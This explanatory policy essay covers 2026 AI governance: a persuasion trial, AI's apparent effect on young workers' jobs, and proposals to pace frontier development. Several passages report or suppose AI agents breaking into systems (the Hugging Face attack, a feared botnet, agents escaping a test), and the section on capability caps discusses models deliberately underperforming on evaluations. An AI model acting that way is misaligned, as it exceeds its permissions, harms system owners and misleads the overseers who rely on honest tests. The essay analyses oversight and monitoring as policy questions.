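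AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Groups of persuaders that made more checkable claims persuaded more, whether or not the claims were true. Participants could barely tell when a partner was making things up.

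The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI model or a professional fundraiser. Compared with the control group, AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the fundraisers raised them by 6.6 pence, a ratio of more than three to one. The ratio is imprecise because the interval for the fundraisers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is more precise, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

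The models tested were already in use, but a developer could run a similar trial before release. Judging by the margin of error in the donation experiment, about 1,150 people per model would give an 80% chance of detecting a five-pence difference between an old model and a new one. Each conversation takes about ten minutes, so such a trial would be far easier to run than an eight-week laboratory trial. It would also suit the EU's code of practice, which requires an assessment of the risk of harmful manipulation.

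### From one conversation to an election

The trial measures how persuasive a model is in a conversation that someone has agreed to have. The model's effect on a country also depends on how many people have such conversations, how long they stay persuaded and what the other side does.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the opinion experiments. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was also no longer detectable.

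If a campaign got 2% of voters to chat with its AI model, an immediate shift of 12.9 points among them would move average opinion by about 0.26 points, and a lasting shift of 1.9 points would move it by less than 0.04 points. These changes are small, but even smaller ones might decide a close election if the campaign reached the right voters on the last day. The calculation would change greatly if people talked with the same persuasive assistant every week, but nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

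The effects of AI persuasion also depend on who has access to it. If only one party can afford the best model, that party gains an advantage. If every party uses models from the same few companies, their efforts may partly cancel out, but the companies gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Cheap persuasion could also help small charities compete with rich ones. These outcomes depend on the market and the law, so a model's test score cannot show which of them will happen.

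### Jobs, where the effect follows adoption

For employment, even the first step of that calculation is missing before release. A test can show that a model completes a task, but the number of workers a firm needs depends on how much it sells:

Workers needed = output / output per worker

If AI lets each worker at a firm produce 25% more, the firm needs 12% fewer workers if sales grow by 10% (1.10 / 1.25 = 0.88), but 12% more if lower prices raise sales by 40% (1.40 / 1.25 = 1.12). Evaluating the model cannot show how customers will react.

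Economists therefore study what happens afterwards. They usually combine a score for each occupation's exposure to AI with employment records, as Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) did this with American payroll data covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, up to June 2026.

The study found no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment in its sample rose by about 6% after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

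Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Most of the gap came from firms hiring fewer young people, with little sign of extra dismissals. It was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, and base pay hardly changed. Earlier versions of the study reported declines of 13% and 16%, but those came from a different calculation. On the present measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and grew by four points over the next 11 months.

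Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and exposed and less exposed jobs were already diverging at times before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in their sample, which has few very small firms, than in national surveys.

Other countries show similar patterns, and the cause is similarly uncertain. The World Internet Conference cites a Bank of Korea study in which employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 in four years, with 268,000 of those jobs in industries highly exposed to AI. The bank could not determine how much of the fall was due to AI. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found weaker hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain from 2022. ChatGPT came out on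 30 November that year, so any decline that began earlier must have had at least one other cause.

### Remote work as a rival explanation

Remote work is one possible reason firms might hire fewer beginners in jobs exposed to AI. Many of the most exposed jobs are desk jobs that people can do from home, and beginners are harder to train remotely. A firm that went remote during the pandemic might therefore hire fewer beginners regardless of what AI can do.

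The gap remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for remote work, partly with data from the economists Lambert and Schindler. Brynjolfsson's team also argues that remote work would not predict a gap that is both confined to the young and concentrated in jobs where AI automates tasks. The concentration in those jobs is the stronger evidence against remote work as the cause. The age pattern fits both explanations, because beginners would also suffer most if remote work made them harder to train.

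Controlling for remote work cannot reliably separate its effect from AI's, because jobs exposed to AI also tend to be easy to do from home. The two causes could also reinforce each other, for instance if a manager who finds training a junior over video calls tiresome gives the work to an AI agent instead. AI probably explains some of the gap, but a government that attributed all 19% to AI would go well beyond the evidence.

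### Monitoring after release

A release decision is also a poor way to protect entry-level jobs, because employers can choose among many models and would mostly switch to a competitor's if one were withheld. Support for training and first jobs would help young workers whether the cause is AI or remote work, and a government can adjust it as the evidence changes.

To do that, it needs measurements that continue for years. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), which summarises the payroll study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues announce a dashboard that will update its main results every month. China's five-year plan also calls for monitoring AI's effect on employment. But statistics alone will not show what caused a change in employment. A natural next step is to compare firms that adopt AI with firms that do not, though the adopters may differ in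 other ways, such as growing faster. A government could get clearer evidence by introducing AI tools in its own offices at different, randomly chosen times and comparing how many junior staff each office hires.

Some uses of a model can be tested in a trial before they are widely adopted, even if not before the model is released. The World Internet Conference describes a trial in which nearly 1,000 high school students practised mathematics. Students with an AI tutor that could give them the answers did better in practice, but after losing access they scored about 17% lower in examinations than students who had never had it. A school system could require such a trial before buying a product for every classroom. The model's developer could hardly have run the trial, because the harm depended on how one product used the model to teach one subject.

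Monitoring needs review dates and some agreement on what would prompt action. For example, a labour ministry might decide to expand apprenticeships if the gap also exceeds 10% in national surveys for two years running. The figure is partly arbitrary, but fixing it in advance makes it harder to explain away each new result. To monitor persuasion, a government could combine tests of new models with regular surveys of how often people discuss politics with AI.

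Two-thirds of the 24 countries in the readiness review have fairly stable ways of spotting signs of risk, but only a quarter have such ways of reporting incidents or of registering and auditing AI systems. Without the records these produce, a ministry may notice that something has changed but be unable to tell which uses of AI were involved.

Slow monitoring also harms people. The payroll study first reported the gap in August 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT came out, and still cannot determine how much of it AI caused. People who were 22 when ChatGPT came out have since turned 26 and left the age group that the study follows most closely. Tracking the same people over time would show whether those who missed a first job in an exposed occupation found one later.

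## Proposals to set the pace of development by safety findings

The payroll study shows how far evidence can lag behind the models it concerns. Governments can try to collect evidence faster or to slow development until the evidence catches up. In the second half of 2026, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies supported slowing development, as did several chief executives in some form. No government seems to have adopted the idea by early December.

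### The employees' letter

Employees of frontier AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July, eight days after OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* counted 1,134 signatories, including chief executives and chief scientists, at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The number had reached 1,324 by early August, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

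The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Zvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they asked for preparation, not a change of pace now. People could therefore sign without believing any current model was too dangerous, which probably made it easier for employees of competing companies to agree.

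They argue that no single company or country can slow down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by going ahead. The day after the letter appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow down.

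### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) and gave two reasons for it. First, he writes that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The second reason is the attack on Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is his own forecast, whereas the investigators of the attack studied what weaker agents had done in about a week.

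His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR's, permanent access like that of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult.
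3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei says that pacing means giving companies enough time to make models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, rather than halting training.

He also says he saw little sense in a slowdown in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or mount a cyberattack, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. He compares studying those models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can examine, and he believes an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

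### Replies from rivals and the president

Altman agreed with the call for pacing and promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities from the public would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened during internal testing.

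Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied on 15 September that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and noted that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist David Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial incentives encourage a race to the bottom, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Amodei's company was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. His objection is a good argument against a voluntary agreement on pace, but it does not apply to a limit that a legislature sets.

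### Whether AI now speeds up AI research

Amodei's first reason can be roughly measured, and Anthropic has published two findings on it that seem to conflict. In September, the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The same month, its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling of the rate of progress.

Both can be true, because the index measures who does the work and the system card concerns how fast results arrive. Suppose that the 26% is a share of working time, that Claude does this part instantly, and that the rest goes no faster than before. The whole job then takes 74% as long, so research speeds up by a factor of

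1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35

To double the speed, the company would also have to do the remaining 74% of the work about 1.5 times as fast. That is possible, because Claude helps with work it does not lead and writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic merges into its systems. But much research time goes into waiting for experiments and deciding which to run, and writing code faster does little to shorten either.

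The 26% also warrants some caution because Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and humans had to spend time supervising the work Claude led. METR's later estimate suggests a larger speed-up than the simple calculation does, though the low end of its range is close to what the 26% alone would give.

A single fast quarter might result from one good idea or a new data centre, so it makes sense to require that the faster pace be "sustained" before concluding that AI has doubled it. But if a precaution starts only after a doubling has lasted a year, the company will already have made as much progress as it used to make in two years.

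It is still harder to tell whether the acceleration will feed on itself, the subject of *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) by Cunningham and colleagues. A simplified calculation gives an idea of what matters. Suppose that each doubling of capability makes research *f* times as fast, but that the next doubling needs *g* times as much research because the easy discoveries are gone. Then

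time for the next doubling = time for the last one × *g* / *f*

If *f* is 1.5 and *g* is 2, each doubling takes a third longer than the one before, so progress slows even though AI is helping. If *f* is 2 and *g* is 1.5, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. If the first takes eight months, the next three take 6, 4.5 and about 3.4 months, and the infinite series of doublings would take 32 months in total. In practice, chips, electricity and the time that experiments take would eventually stop progress from following that series.

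Anthropic's index gives some information about *f* and almost none about *g*, so a rise from 1% to 26% fits either case. Higher spending could also produce a period of fast progress without any feedback, which is closer to Naam's reading of the evidence.

Even a modest acceleration in AI progress affects safety work by leaving less time to evaluate each model. If evaluators need three months to study a new model properly, they can finish easily when capability doubles every eight months, but will barely finish before the model is out of date when it doubles every three and a half months.

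### When a delay is worth its cost

How fast AI is advancing does not settle whether a developer should wait. A delay pays if the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds its cost:

*p* × *d* × *H* × (1 − *r*) > *C*

Here *p* is the chance that the model has a serious fault, *d* is the chance that the developer finds and fixes it during the delay, *H* is the harm it would otherwise cause, and *r* is the share of that harm that a rival would cause anyway. *C* is the loss from waiting, including the benefits that users miss.

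In an invented example, *p* is 5%, *d* is 60%, *H* is $100 billion and *C* is $2 billion. With no rival, the delay prevents an expected $3 billion in harm, which is more than its $2 billion cost. If a rival would cause half the harm anyway (*r* = 0.5), the delay prevents only an expected $1.5 billion and is not worth its cost. With these numbers, the delay is worth its cost only if *r* is below one-third.

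Amodei's point about 2023 concerns *d*. With nothing to study, *d* was close to zero, so no level of danger could have justified waiting under this formula. A safety test mostly provides information about *p*. The delay in the example is worthwhile once *p* exceeds 3.3% without a rival, or 6.7% with *r* at 0.5. If a test result raised the developer's estimate from 5% to 7%, the delay would be worthwhile in both cases.

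No existing test estimates *p* that precisely, as METR's three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest. A rule that ties the pace of development to safety findings therefore probably has to use thresholds agreed in advance, with a margin for error, rather than a calculation of the risk.

A longer delay is not always better. If each six weeks of delay has a 60% chance of fixing a fault that remains, extending the delay from six weeks to twelve raises *d* only from 0.6 to 0.84. With no rival, the second six weeks prevents another 1.2 billion in expected harm but costs another 2 billion. Someone can therefore consistently support a short delay and oppose an indefinite pause. If faults take years to fix, someone can also consistently support an indefinite pause and oppose a short delay, because the short delay would achieve almost nothing.

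### What a rival would do anyway

The share *r* depends on the kind of harm. If one company's training has given its model a tendency to break into other people's systems, *r* is low, because a rival's model may not have that tendency. The share is higher if both companies train in similar ways, and several companies had such incidents in 2026. If the danger is a general skill at finding software flaws, *r* is high, because open-weight models soon catch up and holding back one model mostly postpones the harm.

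Among American companies, *r* is probably substantial for most dangers. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote in November that the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If all the American companies slowed down together, *r* would depend mainly on foreign developers.

Competition law is an obstacle to coordination between AI companies, because an agreement between competitors to bring out better products more slowly looks much like a cartel. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss joint limits. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request a ruse. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*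 argues that the rules he wants would burden small companies most and protect Anthropic from their competition.

The formula gives another reason to distrust a private agreement. A company bears only part of the harm its model does. If it expected to pay for a fifth of the damage, the delay in the example would save it only 0.6 billion and cost it 2 billion, so it would lose money by delaying even if it had no rival. Companies would therefore tend to agree on limits that suit them, which may be far weaker than the public would want. A law could set stricter limits for everyone without letting competitors bargain over them in private.

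Amodei calls regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective method because it covers those unwilling to cooperate. He suggests pursuing voluntary standards in parallel because "passing laws can take time", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He and his critics disagree less on this point than the word "cartel" suggests, though a waiver granted for an emergency might remain in force after the emergency ends.

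### China's part in the calculation

Amodei wants to keep *r* low abroad by limiting what Chinese developers can obtain. He supports controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another company's model without permission. Anthropic also argues that democracies hold a substantial lead in computing power and should not waste it.

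*America First*, from the newsletter mtslive, suggests measuring how much of each foreign release depends on what American models have already made public. If the share is large, slowing American releases would also slow foreign developers, and *r* would be smaller than it looks. *America First* acknowledges that this is speculation. It also notes that slowing public releases may not slow progress inside companies much, so a limit on releases might preserve the American lead while doing little about dangers that arise during development.

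Such measures look hostile from Beijing. The state newspaper China Daily called the American companies' alliance a response to Chinese competition that aimed to "blunt China's AI advance", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. China Daily compared the proposed coordination to a club that writes its rules before announcing the guest list, but it also called for cooperation where neither country can manage the consequences alone.

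The chip controls in Amodei's plan may widen the American lead and so make it safer to slow down, but they also give China less reason to join the third step. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that the United States wants both countries to slow down only after making sure that it stays ahead.

### Checking that others have slowed down

An agreement lowers *r* only if each side believes that the other is keeping it. Suppose that a rival causes none of the harm if it slows down and half of it if it secretly continues. If *q* is the chance that it cheats, the expected value of *r* is 0.5*q*. In the example, the delay is still worthwhile as long as *q* is below two-thirds, so inspections only have to keep the chance of cheating below that level.

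Inspections have to be better in a closer race, where a cheating rival could also take the lead. If that prospect raised *C* from 2 billion to 2.7 billion, *r* would have to stay below 0.1 and *q* below 20%.

Embedded evaluators are the most developed idea for verification inside companies. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had access to new Claude models since mid-October, with privileges similar to those of employees. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi welcomes such arrangements but thinks the companies have not given the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

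The American Conservative also questions the evaluators' independence. It writes that Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic, partly funds METR, and that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as another evaluator. METR has published findings that Anthropic might have preferred to avoid, including its estimate of faster progress. Still, letting a company choose and pay its own inspector creates a conflict of interest, as letting a bank hire its own supervisor would. A legislature could remove this conflict by having a public body assign the evaluators and collect the fees.

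There is no equivalent between countries. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), in a collection from Tsinghua University, describes verification problems and a lack of strategic trust as obstacles to deeper talks on military AI. A limit on training would meet similar obstacles, since inspectors would need to examine the software that each side most wants to keep secret.

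### A speed limit for AI that builds AI

On 30 November Amodei turned his plan into an outline for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, again rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes five principles. As Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarises them, a law would require:

- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally
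- independent tests, with government power to block unsafe models
- embedded evaluators
- a waiting period, possibly 60 to 90 days, before a powerful new model may help develop its successors
- safety thresholds that a company must meet before it advances its models further

The last principle ties the pace of development most directly to safety findings. The waiting period applies regardless of the test results, although a qualified agency could extend it.

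A fixed wait has the advantage of slowing development proportionally more as research gets faster. If a company needs 120 days to produce each new generation of models with help from the last, a 90-day wait adds at most 75% to that time. If automation cuts the 120 days to 30, the same wait makes each generation take four times as long. However fast research becomes, a 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year to build on one another, while a 14-day wait allows about 26. Amodei compares the wait to the control rod of a nuclear reactor for this reason. The rule is much weaker if older models can do the same work nearly as well, since companies could keep using them during the wait.

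Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version for its new frontier models and exempts safety work. The exemption will be hard to police because a better method for finding errors in a model's reasoning may improve both its safety and its capability.

Nine months after it dropped its pledge to pause, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It says that it wants to improve the model's security and alignment, that no incident prompted the delay, and that it will wait longer if it is not satisfied in January. It has also suspended general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. These are serious costs for a company that had just sold shares to the public. But Anthropic will decide whether to continue based on its own judgement of its progress, and outsiders have no published standard for checking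 that judgement.

The industry did not visibly slow down either. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) notes that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, and Freedom Bunker lists four Gemini 4 models that Google had released since mid-October. In the formula's terms, Anthropic accepted the cost *C* with no sign that *r* had fallen.

Critics attacked the outline from both sides. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said slowing down was not enough and promoted a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei would align the models but not the officials with power to switch them off. Zvi supports mandatory risk reports but doubts a law could stop a reluctant company from meeting the letter of the requirement while ignoring its purpose. He agrees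 with Amodei that a federal law should leave states free to go further and should not shield companies from lawsuits.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would tie the pace of development more closely to measured capabilities. It recommends that the government learn to measure frontier capabilities itself and use the results to adjust rules on how companies divide their computing power. It also offers the option of a cap, which could rise over time, on the capability of the models that companies may use to automate AI research. It suggests measuring capability with a combined index that includes some private benchmarks, to make it harder for companies to train for the test.

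A cap of this kind gives companies a reason to score low. Developers normally want high scores, and evaluators worry mainly about exaggerated ones. Under a cap, evaluators would have to look for models that deliberately underperform or developers who don't try hard enough to bring out a model's full capabilities. This would require deep access to the models and a well-funded public tester. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends giving CAISI at least $84 million a year, more than eight times its current budget.

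### What governments did instead

The White House chose internal controls over limits on the pace of development. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as self-policing, pressing ahead and projecting optimism.

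The companies agreed to four layers of oversight. They would monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether the models enter technical systems in unintended ways. An internal team would check those controls, an independent outside auditor would assess them, and an independent board committee would oversee the other three layers. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. The signatories said it may make sense to "codify these steps into laws or regulations", as reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

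At a meeting on 3 December, officials and the companies set dates, which CNA reported:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety; announce a process for controls that monitor alignment and keep models from accessing systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls in place; aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

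The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so at first they may have little to audit against. The accord could still raise *d*, since better monitoring finds more faults. OpenAI's failure to act on its warnings in June suggests that a separate team with authority over such tests would help. But a company could meet every deadline while training its next model faster than the last.

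According to Xiao and colleagues, the United States and China held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always control nuclear weapons. After a leaders' meeting in Busan in 2025, both sides said they would keep working together on AI, and in May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to launch an intergovernmental dialogue. When Xi visited the United States in September, the two governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on further talks, with the next exchange due by November.

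The incident channel addresses the danger that one country will mistake an AI malfunction for an attack. After the Hugging Face attack, it is easy to imagine agents escaping from an American test and breaking into a Chinese power company, which officials in Beijing might think was deliberate. Xiao warns that governments may find it harder to tell a malfunction from an attack as AI systems become more autonomous. A quick explanation could prevent retaliation, but only if the developer notices the break-in and reports it promptly, which OpenAI did not do in the Australian case. The measures announced in September do not limit how fast either country trains new models.

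The United States has paused research before while it assessed the risks. In October 2014 the government paused new funding for gain-of-function experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread, and asked scientists with other funding to stop voluntarily. The National Institutes of Health commissioned a study of risks and benefits from the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific, and a federal advisory board used it in recommending extra review for the most worrying experiments. The health department adopted a review process in December 2017 and lifted the pause. The study came before the new rules and informed them, which is not clearly true of the assessments in any of the 2026 measures. But the government could stop those experiments largely because it was paying for them, whereas private investors and customers fund frontier AI. The process also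 took 38 months, and by the end of an AI assessment that long, few people would still be using the models it covered.
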